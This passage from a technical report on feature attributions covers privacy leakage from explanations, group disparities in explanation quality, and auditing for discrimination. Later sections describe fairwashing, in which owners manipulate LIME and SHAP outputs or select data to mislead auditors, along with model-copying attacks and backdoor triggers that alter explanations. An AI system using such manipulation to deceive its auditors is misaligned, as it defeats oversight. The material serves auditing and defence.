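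| The attacker derives an explanation from the model's predictions | Limit the detail of predictions too |
| Someone else's explanation is stolen or passed on | Encrypt reports, restrict access and delete old copies |
| An insider uses training or debugging tools | Restrict what staff and auditors can reach |
| The organisation publishes a simplified version of the whole model | Test for leakage before publication, because recalling it is impossible |

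A defence that protects one of a model's outputs can leave another exposed. MemGuard adds noise to a model's probabilities to hide which records were in its training data. Attacks that used the unaltered explanations still distinguished training records from others well, with an area under the curve of 0.872 to 0.885, where 0.5 is guessing. In another study, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by at most 0.65 percentage points. Attackers can also get around query limits by spreading requests over many accounts.

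Restricting access to explanations does not change the model's accuracy or the attribution scores, but it means fewer people can check the explanations, including people with a right to know why a system refused them.

To measure how much an explanation adds to the risk, the tester should run the same attack with and without the explanation, keeping everything else equal. Many studies also changed the attack, which makes their results hard to attribute to the explanation. A sensible minimum for the test would be 10,000 people outside the training data, because with only 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a single person.

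### What to give a patient, an applicant or an auditor

A patient rarely needs a score for every pixel. The hospital can show the detailed map to the clinician and tell the patient in words which finding mattered, if its tests support that claim. It should protect a stored map as carefully as the X-ray. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that saliency maps improved the reconstruction of private images. Removing the X-ray from a report but leaving the map in therefore does not reliably anonymise the report.

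The applicant needs the main reasons for her refusal, and the lender's letter lists at most four factors, without numbers. If there are ten possible factors, an ordered list of one to four of them can take 5,860 forms, so it reveals less than 13 bits of information. Ten scores stored as 32-bit numbers can contain up to 320 bits. The applicant loses little by not receiving the scores if the lender's faithfulness test covers the named factors, because the letter doesn't state how large their effects are.

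Telling a rejected loan applicant which change would reverse the decision helps her, but it also reveals where the model's decision boundary lies. Oksuz and colleagues report that one such method, used on home-loan data, let an attacker identify 5.13% of training records at a false-positive rate of 1%. In several tests on other data, the attack performed close to random guessing. In a separate study, researchers used about 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original model on 93% of census records. The lender can limit what it reveals and keep most of the benefit by giving one tested suggestion with each real application, instead of offering an online tool that answers unlimited hypothetical questions.

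An auditor needs more than either of them, because clipped or noisy scores could hide the problem under investigation, and an auditor who sees only finished explanations cannot tell whether they are misleading. The lender should let the auditor run the actual model and compute exact attributions on the lender's own systems, while logging every query and preventing the auditor from taking copies. In the EU, the lender cannot cite trade secrecy to withhold an explanation from a supervisory authority or a court.

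## Comparing explanation quality across groups of people

Attributions should be as faithful, stable and simple for one group of people as for another, and an auditor who can compute exact attributions can also check whether they are. A difference in any of these qualities is an explanation disparity, which can do harm even if the model is equally accurate for both groups.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the patient's postcode and the name of the hospital. The explanations for men show this, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgement. The explanations for women wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors accept diagnoses they should have questioned, and more women are misdiagnosed. Unequal stability can do similar damage, because a doctor who keeps seeing different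 attribution maps for similar patients in one group may stop using a sound model for that group.

### Measuring the difference

An average over everyone can hide a disparity. If faithfulness is 0.95 for 900 people and 0.60 for the other 100, the average is 0.915, and a hospital that looks only at this figure will not notice that a tenth of its patients get poor explanations. The comparison has to go group by group:

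1. Choose the groups, the metrics and the smallest gap that would matter before seeing any results.
2. Compute each metric for every person with the same model and settings, then average it within each group.
3. Test whether the groups differ by more than chance. Dai and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether a random member of one group is as likely to score above as below a random member of the other.
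4. Correct for the number of tests. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests.
5. Report how large each difference is, because in a big sample even a trivial one can be statistically significant.

A common measure of size is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread within the groups:

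$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_M - \bar{x}_F}{\sqrt{(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_F^2)/2}}$$

A d of 0.2 is small by convention. If the scores are normally distributed, a random man scores higher than a random woman about 56% of the time.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, propose two other figures. With $F_j$ for the faithfulness in group $j$ and $\bar{F}$ for the average over everyone, they are

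$$\Delta = \max_j \big(\bar{F} - F_j\big), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \text{average of } |F_j - F_k| \text{ over all pairs of groups}$$

In the hospital example, these are 0.315 and 0.35. The first depends on the size of the groups. With 500 people in each, it would fall to 0.175, even though the explanations would be just as unequal.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a measure by Zhao and colleagues that compares the share of people in each group whose explanation reaches a pass mark. This measure suits the imaginary lender, which already requires that at least 95% of refusals in each group pass its stability test. Such a rule is hard to apply to small groups. Even if the true pass rate among women is exactly 95%, the rate in a sample of 100 women will be below 95% in 38% of cases.

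Combinations of groups need checking too. Suppose the pass rate is 95% for older men and younger women but 75% for younger men and older women, and all four groups are the same size. Men, women, older applicants and younger applicants then all average 85%, so separate comparisons by sex and by age show no difference. Balagopalan and colleagues left out such combinations because their samples were too small.

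### Six methods on three tabular datasets

Dai and colleagues compared explanations by sex on German Credit and Student Performance, and by race on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether US defendants will reoffend. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and MAPLE, another method that fits a simple model around each input. They measured faithfulness, stability, the number of features with a noticeable score, and whether repeating the calculation gave the same result.

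Of 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant difference between the groups. The table gives the share for each method.

| Method | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 33.3% |
| SHAP | 29.6% |
| Gradient | 22.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% |
| LIME | 11.1% |
| MAPLE | 3.7% |

Dai and colleagues conclude that disparities are more likely when the model is complex. In one faithfulness test, which adds noise to the features that the explanation treats as unimportant, 7 of the 11 significant differences involved the neural network, and its gaps were also wider. But across the four metrics they applied to both models, they found significant differences in 15 of 72 comparisons for the neural network and 13 of 72 for logistic regression. The evidence that complexity matters is therefore mainly the size of the faithfulness gaps.

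The high figure for Integrated Gradients also needs careful interpretation. For logistic regression, Dai and colleagues used a second faithfulness test that compares each explanation with the model's weights, which it treats as the correct answer. The plain gradient is proportional to those weights, so it does equally well for everyone. Integrated Gradients also depends on the person's distance from the baseline, so its ranking of features is meant to vary from person to person. Its one significant difference on this test may reflect the different circumstances of men and women rather than errors in the explanations.

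The study also used too few data splits for any of its 30 significant differences to survive a Bonferroni correction. Each comparison used five averages per group, one from each of five random splits, so the exact test could not produce a p-value below about 0.008. The correction for 162 tests requires 0.0003. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results without the correction, so some of the 30 are probably real, but the study cannot show which.

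### Where the gaps come from

Balagopalan and colleagues studied models that predict income, success in the bar exam, death in intensive care and reoffending. They explained each model using four methods that build a simpler model to imitate it, either around a single person or across the whole dataset. The accuracy of the imitation differed by up to 7% between groups, and for some disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. They say an important cause of these gaps is that other features contain indirect information about group membership. In a simulation, they found that larger gaps may make people's decisions less accurate for some groups than for others.

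Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulated data to separate the possible causes of differences in explanation quality between groups. These disparities grew when typical feature values differed between groups, when the same features predicted the outcome differently in each group, and when the data lacked a relevant feature. The effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. The researchers found consistent results for the last two causes in US census data on income.

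Neither study tested a gradient method. Balagopalan and colleagues chose methods that work with any model, and Mhasawade and colleagues examined LIME, according to *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025).

The same causes could still affect gradients through curvature. Suppose the two agency scores typically differ by 0.05 for men but by only 0.01 for women at the bank that rates applicants by the higher score. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. For a typical woman, a new error in each score would make the other agency's score higher about 24% of the time, which would switch the gradient from one score to the other. For a typical man, this would happen about 0.02% of the time. The bank uses the same formula for everyone, but women get much less stable explanations. Exact Shapley values would hardly change for either sex, so the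 bank could remove most of this disparity by using them instead.

### Men and women in five language models

Dhaini and colleagues extended the comparison to text. They tested the gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input, SHAP and LIME on five models. These were TinyBERT, BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and FairBERTa, a model trained on text with altered gender words to reduce bias. The results may not carry over to current chatbots because all five models date from 2022 or earlier, the largest has about 355 million parameters, and the researchers used them only to classify text.

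They used seven metrics. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the soft versions of both measured faithfulness, and worst-case sensitivity measured stability. For simplicity, they used the share of words that score above 0.1 and the Gini index, which is high when a few words get most of the total score. The data came from three sources:

- **GECO** has 1,610 pairs of sentences that are identical except for gendered words, such as "he" and "she". The model has to name the gender of the whole sentence or, in a harder version, of its subject.
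- **Stereotypes** has 1,675 such pairs, which the researchers generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model decides whether a sentence expresses a common stereotype.
- **COMPAS** has the records of 1,175 women and 4,997 men, rewritten as text. The model predicts reoffending.

The researchers trained every model five times on each dataset. They also trained BERT and GPT-2 on GECO from random weights, so that no earlier training data could influence the result. Of 5,040 comparisons, 72.4% showed a significant difference between the sexes, and 54.8% showed one with a d of at least 0.2 in either direction. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, but they found 3,647 significant results, while chance alone would produce about 250.

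The table shows how often the sexes differed significantly, counted from the published results and leaving out the networks trained from random weights.

| Metric | GECO | Stereotypes | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Soft versions of both | 98% | 17% | 40% |
| Gini index | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| Share of words above 0.1 | 49% | 40% | 57% |
| Worst-case sensitivity | 91% | 53% | 55% |

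Dhaini and colleagues expected GECO to show the most differences, because gender is the label the model predicts. They suggest that soft removal can reduce disparities in the other two datasets. But changing the metric does not change the explanations, so the lower figures may only mean that the soft versions detect less of the disparity in those datasets.

The share of comparisons with a d of at least 0.2 was fairly similar across methods, ranging from 49% for Integrated Gradients to 60% for its input-multiplied version. It was 59% for SHAP, 57% for LIME, and about 51% each for the gradient and Gradient × Input. Integrated Gradients had the most disparities in the 2022 study and the fewest in this one, so neither ranking is a good reason to choose a method for a new model.

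The researchers also suggest that larger models such as RoBERTa may have fewer disparities on COMPAS. Their accuracy figures undermine this suggestion because RoBERTa appears to have predicted the same class for everyone in that dataset, and explanations of such a model are not useful evidence about either sex.

### Is the method or the model responsible?

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods are the main influence on the disparities. They point out that the models classified male and female sentences in GECO about equally well. They also found significant disparities in more than 80% of the runs with BERT and GPT-2 trained only on GECO, where every male sentence has a matching female version.

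The model itself can cause a gap in explanation quality between groups, even if it is equally accurate for both and was trained on balanced data. Suppose a network predicts "female" when it finds a female word and "male" otherwise. It can be perfectly accurate for both sexes. Deleting "she" from a female sentence changes the prediction, but deleting "he" from a male sentence does not, because "male" is the default. An attribution that marks the gendered word therefore has a comprehensiveness close to 1 for female sentences and 0 for male ones, and no other attribution could do better on the male sentences. Balancing the training data does not prevent this, since the random starting weights may determine which sex becomes the default.

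Some of the study's results fit this explanation. For the gradient on GPT-2, in the harder version of GECO, soft comprehensiveness differed significantly between men and women in all five runs. The average d was 0.29, but its standard deviation was 3.90, which is possible only if the scores strongly favoured men in some runs and women in others. The attribution method was the same each time, so the reversals probably came from the trained networks. Dhaini and colleagues also observe that, for a given model, different methods often favour the same sex on faithfulness, and they infer that the model influences the direction of the disparity more than the method does.

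The attribution method matters to some extent. For RoBERTa on GECO, LIME and SHAP explanations almost always differed in simplicity between the sexes, while gradient-based ones rarely did. Dhaini and colleagues also found that the differences had a similar direction in pretrained networks and those trained from random weights, which suggests a systematic cause. That cause could be the English language, in which "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so male and female words don't match one to one even in a balanced dataset.

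GECO allows a more direct test because researchers know which words indicate gender. They could measure the comprehensiveness of an explanation that marks exactly those words, separately for men and women. If these scores also differ between the groups, the model accounts for at least part of the gap. Subtracting each method's score from the best attainable score for the same sentence would then show how much the method adds to the gap.

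### Grad-CAM maps of men and women

There is less evidence on images. Popoola and Sheppard report a 2023 finding by Strauch and colleagues that Grad-CAM maps were less concentrated for men than for women and matched the relevant features less well. Popoola and Sheppard give no figures, and the result does not show whether Grad-CAM or the classifier caused the difference, since a classifier that uses a larger part of the image for men should produce a more spread-out map.

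Readers should also treat their summaries of other work with caution. They say Begley and colleagues found SHAP and LIME less faithful and stable for minority patients, but Dai and colleagues describe the same 2020 paper as an extension of SHAP that explains unfairness in a model. A hospital should check the original studies and measure the gap on its own images before relying on either finding.

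### Five proposed axioms

In May 2026, Popoola and Sheppard proposed a general definition of fair explanations. Among people with the same task-relevant features $x_{\text{rel}}$, the explanations $E$ should have the same distribution whatever the protected attribute $A$:

$$P(E \mid x_{\text{rel}}, A = a) = P(E \mid x_{\text{rel}}, A = b)$$

They derive five axioms from this definition and from existing metrics. These axioms are requirements for the whole system, including the model and the people who read its explanations, whereas completeness and linearity follow from a method's formula.

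| Axiom | Requirement | Check for the imaginary lender |
|---|---|---|
| Process consistency | Similar people in different groups get similar explanations | Compare the reasons given to men and women with similar finances |
| Counterfactual stability | Changing only the protected attribute leaves the explanation nearly unchanged | Change the recorded sex and compute the scores again |
| Distributional parity | Explanations have nearly the same distribution in each group | Compare how often each reason appears in letters to men and to women |
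| Actionability symmetry | Acting on an explanation costs each group the same on average | Compare the changes that refused men and women would need to make |
| Epistemic accessibility | Each group can understand, contest and act on explanations equally well | Test the letters with readers from each group |

Popoola and Sheppard say that no existing metric covers the last axiom. The lender's reading test is a start if the lender reports the results by group.

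The first three axioms test whether explanations are alike, not whether they are equally good. A method that gave every applicant the same scores would satisfy all three and would also pass a stability test. The axioms can also conflict with faithfulness. If the model uses an applicant's sex directly, a faithful attribution has to change when the recorded sex changes, and a method that hid the change would do better on counterfactual stability. Distributional parity is stricter than the definition it is based on because it ignores differences in relevant features. If refused men have more debt and refused women have lower incomes, faithful letters will name debt more often for men, which violates parity. A lender can use the axioms to look for differences that need an explanation, but it should not alter its attributions to satisfy the axioms.

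### When one group's cases are harder to predict

Equal scores on a metric are not always the right goal. Suppose a model's average confidence in its prediction is 0.90 for men and 0.60 for women, because it has less information about women. If removing all the evidence returns the probability to 0.50, a perfect explanation produces a drop of 0.40 for men and 0.10 for women. A method that produces drops of 0.32 and 0.08 achieves 80% of the possible drop for both groups, even though its comprehensiveness score is four times as high for men.

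Dai and colleagues make a similar point about simplicity. A model may use more features for one group than for another, so forcing the explanations to be equally short could make them less faithful. They accept that a gap in stability may also come from the model, but say that a gap in faithfulness always indicates a problem with the explanation method. The comprehensiveness example shows that this last claim is too strong, at least for metrics whose best possible score depends on the model.

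Adjusting for difficulty can also hide a disparity in the model itself. In the example, the explanations may describe the model equally well for both sexes, but the model is still less accurate for women, perhaps because the bank never collected the information that would predict their repayments. The bank should report the raw gap, the adjusted gap, and the model's accuracy for each group.

Equality alone is also not enough, since a supplier could close the gap in the hospital example by lowering the faithfulness of everyone's explanations to 0.60. A better rule is to require every group to reach the minimum faithfulness required to support the stated claim, and then to investigate any gap that remains above it. If the claim is that certain factors led to a refusal, the fact that women's cases were harder to predict does not excuse giving them unreliable reasons.

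### Attempts to close the gap

Balagopalan and colleagues trained the simple models that serve as explanations with either equal weight on each group or more weight on the groups with the worst fit. This narrowed the gaps between groups in some settings but did not eliminate them. Gradient methods do not train a separate explanation model, so they cannot use this reweighting.

Other researchers change the data or the predictive model. Popoola and Sheppard describe work by Wang and Wu, who modify the training data until the attributions have a similar distribution in each group. Their own method is closer to this report's subject because it uses Integrated Gradients during training. It computes attributions relative to the average member of each group with the same outcome, and penalises the model when those attributions differ. For a linear model with weights $w$ and group averages $b_1$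 and $b_0$, the penalty is

$$\| w \odot (b_1 - b_0) \|^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists feature by feature. Suppose approved men earn 4 on average, approved women earn 3, and both owe 1. If income has a weight of 1, the penalty is 1, all of it due to income. Training can reduce it by giving income less weight, which makes the explanations more alike but also changes who gets a loan. It does not make the attributions more faithful to the new model.

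A lender that uses Integrated Gradients can look for the cause of a gap in explanation quality between groups before changing its model. If the attribution scores for one group don't sum closely to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline, the lender can use more integration steps. If the model lacks a feature that matters mostly for that group, the lender can collect the data and retrain. After each change, the lender has to repeat the tests for all groups, because a change that helps one group can hurt another.

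## Using attributions to look for discrimination

A model can treat groups unfairly even when its explanations are equally good for every group. Auditors often hope that attributions will reveal this unfairness. They take a high score on a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, as evidence of bias, and a score near zero as evidence that there is none.

A high attribution score for a sensitive attribute is a reason to investigate. If the attribution is faithful, the model uses the attribute, but this may be justified, as when a model of breast cancer risk uses sex. The attribution can also be wrong. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations of a fair model sometimes wrongly show reliance on sensitive features. An auditor can check whether the model uses the attribute by changing its recorded value and running the model again. A score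 near zero is much weaker evidence, because the model can still discriminate through other features that stand in for the attribute.

### A postcode that stands in for ethnicity

Suppose a bank scores its applicants with

$$f = i - 2p + 0 \cdot g$$

where $i$ is monthly income in thousands of euros, $p$ is 1 for a postcode in the north of the city and 0 elsewhere, and $g$ is 1 for members of an ethnic minority. The bank approves scores of at least 2. Every applicant in this example has an income of 3. The table gives Integrated Gradients scores relative to someone with the same income who lives outside the north and does not belong to the minority.

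| | Minority applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the north | 80% | 20% |
| Score for ethnicity | 0 | 0 |
| Average score for postcode | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Approved | 20% | 80% |

The model gives ethnicity no weight, so its score of 0 is correct here, although Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem means that a feature with a score of 0 can still influence the output. The bank could delete ethnicity from its records without changing any decision, and it would still approve minority applicants a quarter as often as others with the same income.

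Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, prove that the usual inference holds for a linear model whose features are statistically independent. It can fail when the features are related, even if the attribution method accounts for this. In their counterexample, a feature $x$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a person's group is its square, 1 or 4. The model outputs $x$. The Shapley value for group membership is 0 for everyone, even in the version that allows for correlated features, because $x$ averages 0 in both groups. But with a cut-off of 1.5, half of group 4 would pass and nobody in group 1 would.

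### Group words in hate-speech detection

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well attributions find bias when the input names the group. The researchers used models that classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, they recorded the largest attribution on a word that identified a race, gender or religion. They then swapped the word for one that identified another group and measured how much the probability of the predicted class changed. If attributions reveal bias, the comments with the largest attributions on these words should also show the largest changes in probability.

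The table gives the correlation between the two for race. BERT is an older model that the researchers trained for the task, and Qwen3-4B is a small language model from 2025 that they only prompted. The researchers got one score per word from a gradient method by either averaging the scores across the word's embedding or taking the length of the vector of scores, which loses the sign.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
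|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × Input, length | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient × Input, average | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, average | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Hiding the word and measuring the absolute effect | 0.66 | 0.26 |

A correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. Such scores can help an auditor decide which predictions to check first, but they cannot show whether a particular prediction is biased. A more faithful attribution isn't necessarily better at finding bias. On Qwen3-4B, averaging the Integrated Gradients scores gave better comprehensiveness than taking their length, but was far worse at finding bias. Wang and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests hide words anywhere in the text, whereas the bias test swaps only the group word.

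The gradient seemed to sort predictions well. The researchers took 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B and flagged the half with the largest gradients on group words. Swapping the group word changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other half. The researchers also asked Qwen3-4B whether bias had influenced its answers. Its replies indicated bias for only 86 predictions, and the swap had less effect on those than on the rest.

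The gradient's success may come partly from the model's confidence. When a model is almost certain, the gradient of its probability and the effect of most swaps are both small. Wang and colleagues found that raw scores worked better than scores scaled to a common size, which fits this explanation. A tester could check the explanation by computing the same correlation for randomly chosen words.

Attributions did not reliably identify the fairest of several models. The researchers compared seven versions of each trained model and four of each prompted one. No attribution method consistently ranked the versions as well as running the swap test on a few hundred other comments, which often takes less computation. Neither approach predicted gaps in error rates between groups better than chance. Small samples may partly explain this. With 250 comments per group and an accuracy of 80%, the difference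 in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, and none of the BERT versions had an accuracy gap between races above 3.1 points.

### Training a model to ignore group words

Wang and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that penalizes large attributions on group words. The table shows the racial gaps in BERT, in percentage points, when they used Integrated Gradients for the penalty. They tuned a separate model for each row, so the four results may come from different models.

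| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 |
| Gap in false positives | 1.04 | 3.34 |
| Gap in false negatives | 8.85 | 2.14 |
| Average effect of swapping the group word | 3.64 | 2.98 |

The penalty greatly reduced the gap in false negatives, which are toxic comments the model missed, and lowered accuracy by at most one point. But two of the four measures got worse. The identical values of 3.34 may be a copying error, so the size of those increases is uncertain.

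A simpler remedy, training on extra copies of the comments with the group words swapped, reduced the swap effect to about 0.5, compared with 1.5 and 2.8 for two penalties based on Gradient × Input. This is unsurprising, since the remedy trains the model on what the measure tests. It also widened BERT's racial gap in false negatives from 10 to 18 points. Combining both remedies lowered the swap effect to between 0.001 and 0.2, but the researchers give no accuracy for these models, and a model that ignored its input would score 0.

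The penalty can make later audits harder because it trains the model to produce small scores on the words an auditor would examine. After gradient-based training of this kind, Integrated Gradients became worse at finding biased predictions, but the length of the plain gradient was still useful. An auditor should ask whether the developer used attributions in training, and include a method that the developer did not use.

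### Can people find bias with these maps?

In a small human audit, annotators saw 48 comments about race with the models' predictions and attributions, and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the swap test results when they saw the absolute effect of hiding each word, and 0.40 when they saw attention weights. For Gradient × Input, the correlation was 0.12 using lengths and −0.08 using averages. The annotators still found the length version the easiest of the six explanations to interpret.

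With 48 independent comments, a correlation has to be at least about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that Gradient × Input helped. The annotators also never rated bias without an explanation, so it is unclear how much the better methods helped beyond reading the comment alone.

The study covers only words that identify a group. Wang and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues, who found that toxicity classifiers were biased against African-American English. A comment in that dialect may contain no word that identifies a group, so this kind of audit would miss the bias, just as a score for ethnicity misses bias that works through postcode.

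### Comparing whole distributions of attributions

Mougan and colleagues propose looking at the scores of all the other features together. If the model treats two groups alike, they argue, nobody should be able to tell from a person's attribution which group she belongs to. Their test has three steps:

1. Compute attributions for people from both groups, leaving out any score for the protected attribute.
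2. Train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from these scores.
3. Test the inspector on new people by measuring the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.

In the postcode example, the inspector reaches an AUC of 0.80 from the postcode scores alone, and examining the inspector shows which feature separates the groups. The result depends on the attribution method. Because the bank's model is linear, its plain gradient is (1, −2, 0) for every applicant, so an inspector that received only gradients would do no better than guessing, even though the groups' approval rates are 20% and 80%.

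Mougan and colleagues use Shapley values. These are complete, meaning that they sum to the model's output minus a fixed baseline output, so if the values have the same distribution in both groups, the outputs do too. The same proof works for Integrated Gradients if everyone has the same baseline, but not for the plain gradient, which isn't complete.

Attributions can differ between groups even when predictions don't, so the test can detect differences that comparing predictions cannot. Suppose a bank adds up points for savings and income. Women average −2 for savings and +2 for income, men average the opposite, and the totals have the same distribution. Scores and approval rates are then the same for both groups, but the inspector can easily tell the groups apart from their attributions. The inspector also ignores features that differ between groups but don't affect the output, which a comparison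 of the raw data would include.

It is debatable whether this bank treats women unequally, because it applies one formula to everyone and the attributions differ because the applicants' finances do. Popoola and Sheppard describe a more troubling hypothetical lender, whose model penalises debt more in one group and rewards income more in the other, even for applicants with identical finances. The inspector could flag both lenders. To distinguish them, the auditor has to compare men and women with the same finances, whose attributions would match at the first lender but not at the second.

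An AUC near 0.5 isn't proof of equal treatment either, because a better inspector might still find a difference. The test doesn't require the auditor to know who later repaid, so *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) recommends such tests for monitoring a model on new data before its predictions affect anyone. The auditor still needs to know which group each person belongs to.

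### When the owner controls the explanation

An auditor cannot always trust that attributions come from the real model. A company that faces a penalty for discrimination has a reason to make its explanations look harmless, a practice called fairwashing. Slack and colleagues manipulated LIME and SHAP explanations in this way, and other researchers have made unfair models look fair through other kinds of explanation. Ferry and colleagues add that a model's owner can mislead an auditor just by choosing which records to hand over. They also note that manipulation is particularly hard to detect when explanations come from a remote service.

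People are poorly placed to notice when an explanation has been manipulated. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes one study in which users trusted a model less when its explanation included race or gender, and more when it included features from the relevant field. In another, 140 participants judged predictions about film reviews, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them.

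The defences that Baniecki and Biecek survey protect against different things:

| Defence | What it protects against | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing SHAP or LIME on realistic records only, or removing abnormal ones | Models that behave differently on artificial test records | An auditor who can query the model |
| Averaging several attribution methods | Inputs altered to distort one method | Anyone who can compute the attributions |
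| Training for stable attributions | Altered inputs | The model's owner |
| Certified explanations | Changes to the inputs or weights within stated limits | Someone with access to the weights |

The first defence has worked in experiments against the best-known attack on SHAP and LIME. The defences for gradient methods mostly assume an honest owner and a dishonest user, so they do little against fairwashing. Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against hidden triggers that change explanations, or against poisoned data.

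### What an auditor can conclude

Query access is not enough for an audit if the owner decides which model answers. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove that an auditor who sees only the answers from an interface the owner runs cannot detect any manipulation that makes those answers meet the fairness threshold. More queries don't help, because they test the interface and not the system that customers deal with.

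They suggest comparing the interface with an independent source, such as what users see. This second source does not have to match perfectly. In their test on US census data, the auditor inferred people's sex from their names with an accuracy of 94.2%. If $q$ is the error rate of this matching and the owner changes a share $\gamma$ of the answers, the expected share of mismatches is

$$\gamma(1 - q) + (1 - \gamma)q$$

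With 127 cross-checks, an honest owner would produce about 7 mismatches, while one who changed 10% of the answers would produce about 19. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report a 70% chance of detecting manipulation with 127 cross-checks in a total of 750 queries. The auditor must estimate the rate of matching errors from outside sources, because an owner who supplies it can pass off manipulation as error.

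An auditor of the imaginary lender could ask refused applicants for their letters, submit the same applications through the lender's interface, and check whether the decisions and named factors match. Mismatches would show that the interface differs from the system in use or that the lender has updated its model, but they would not by themselves prove an intent to deceive.

If no second source exists, an auditor can compare the answers with what she already knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) represents this knowledge as a set of models she could reasonably expect for the task, and requires that set to be close to the truth. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) also considers that an auditor may collude with the owner, which matters when several auditors pool their results.

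Other kinds of access support further conclusions:

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations the owner selected | What the owner chose to disclose | How the model behaves |
| Queries through the owner's interface | How the interface treats each group | Whether customers face the same model |
| Queries and independent decisions | Whether the two sources agree | Why the model treats groups differently |
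| Weights and code | Exact gradients, and the effect of changing any feature | Whether this version made the decisions |
| A random sample of real cases, with groups and outcomes | Approval and error rates by group | Which feature caused a gap |
| Training data | Whether missing data or biased labels could explain a gap | Whether the model learned the bias |

The weights are especially useful for gradient methods because the auditor can use them to compute the attributions herself. She should then run the model on some past applications and check that it reproduces the recorded decisions. Scores with noise added for privacy would be a poor substitute, since Ferry and colleagues report that the noise needed to protect minority groups can make it hard to find the features that stand in for group membership.

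Popoola and Sheppard go further and claim that explanations computed after training can never certify that a decision process is fair. They seem right that such explanations cannot show that discrimination is absent, since even exact attributions for ethnicity did not help in the postcode example. But an auditor who has the model's weights can still demonstrate discrimination by changing a feature and observing the result.

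A simpler model would make her work easier because its bias is easier to see and debate. But Ferry and colleagues report a proof, for one way of simplifying models, that a more complex model can be more accurate and fairer than the simplified one.

### Measuring outcomes by group

The most direct evidence of unequal outcomes is a comparison of the decisions. A common measure is the ratio of approval rates:

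$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{disadvantaged group})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{other group})}$$

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use a threshold of 80%, from a rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The bank in the postcode example has a ratio of 25%. The auditor can find this ratio without attributions, and an owner cannot hide it with a misleading explanation if the decisions come from an independent source.

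Small samples can make the ratio very uncertain. If a lender approves 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio of approval rates is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 109%. A low ratio also does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the groups may differ in ways the lender can legitimately consider. Comparing error rates or similar applicants helps but requires more data.

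Attributions are most useful for finding which feature is responsible for a gap in outcomes, since the outcomes alone don't show this. At the bank, the average postcode score is −1.6 for minority applicants and −0.4 for others, so an auditor would examine postcode first. She can then run the model with every applicant's postcode set outside the north. Every applicant then scores 3 and the bank approves them all, which confirms that postcode caused the gap. If a gap had remained, she would have had to look for another feature, or several acting together.
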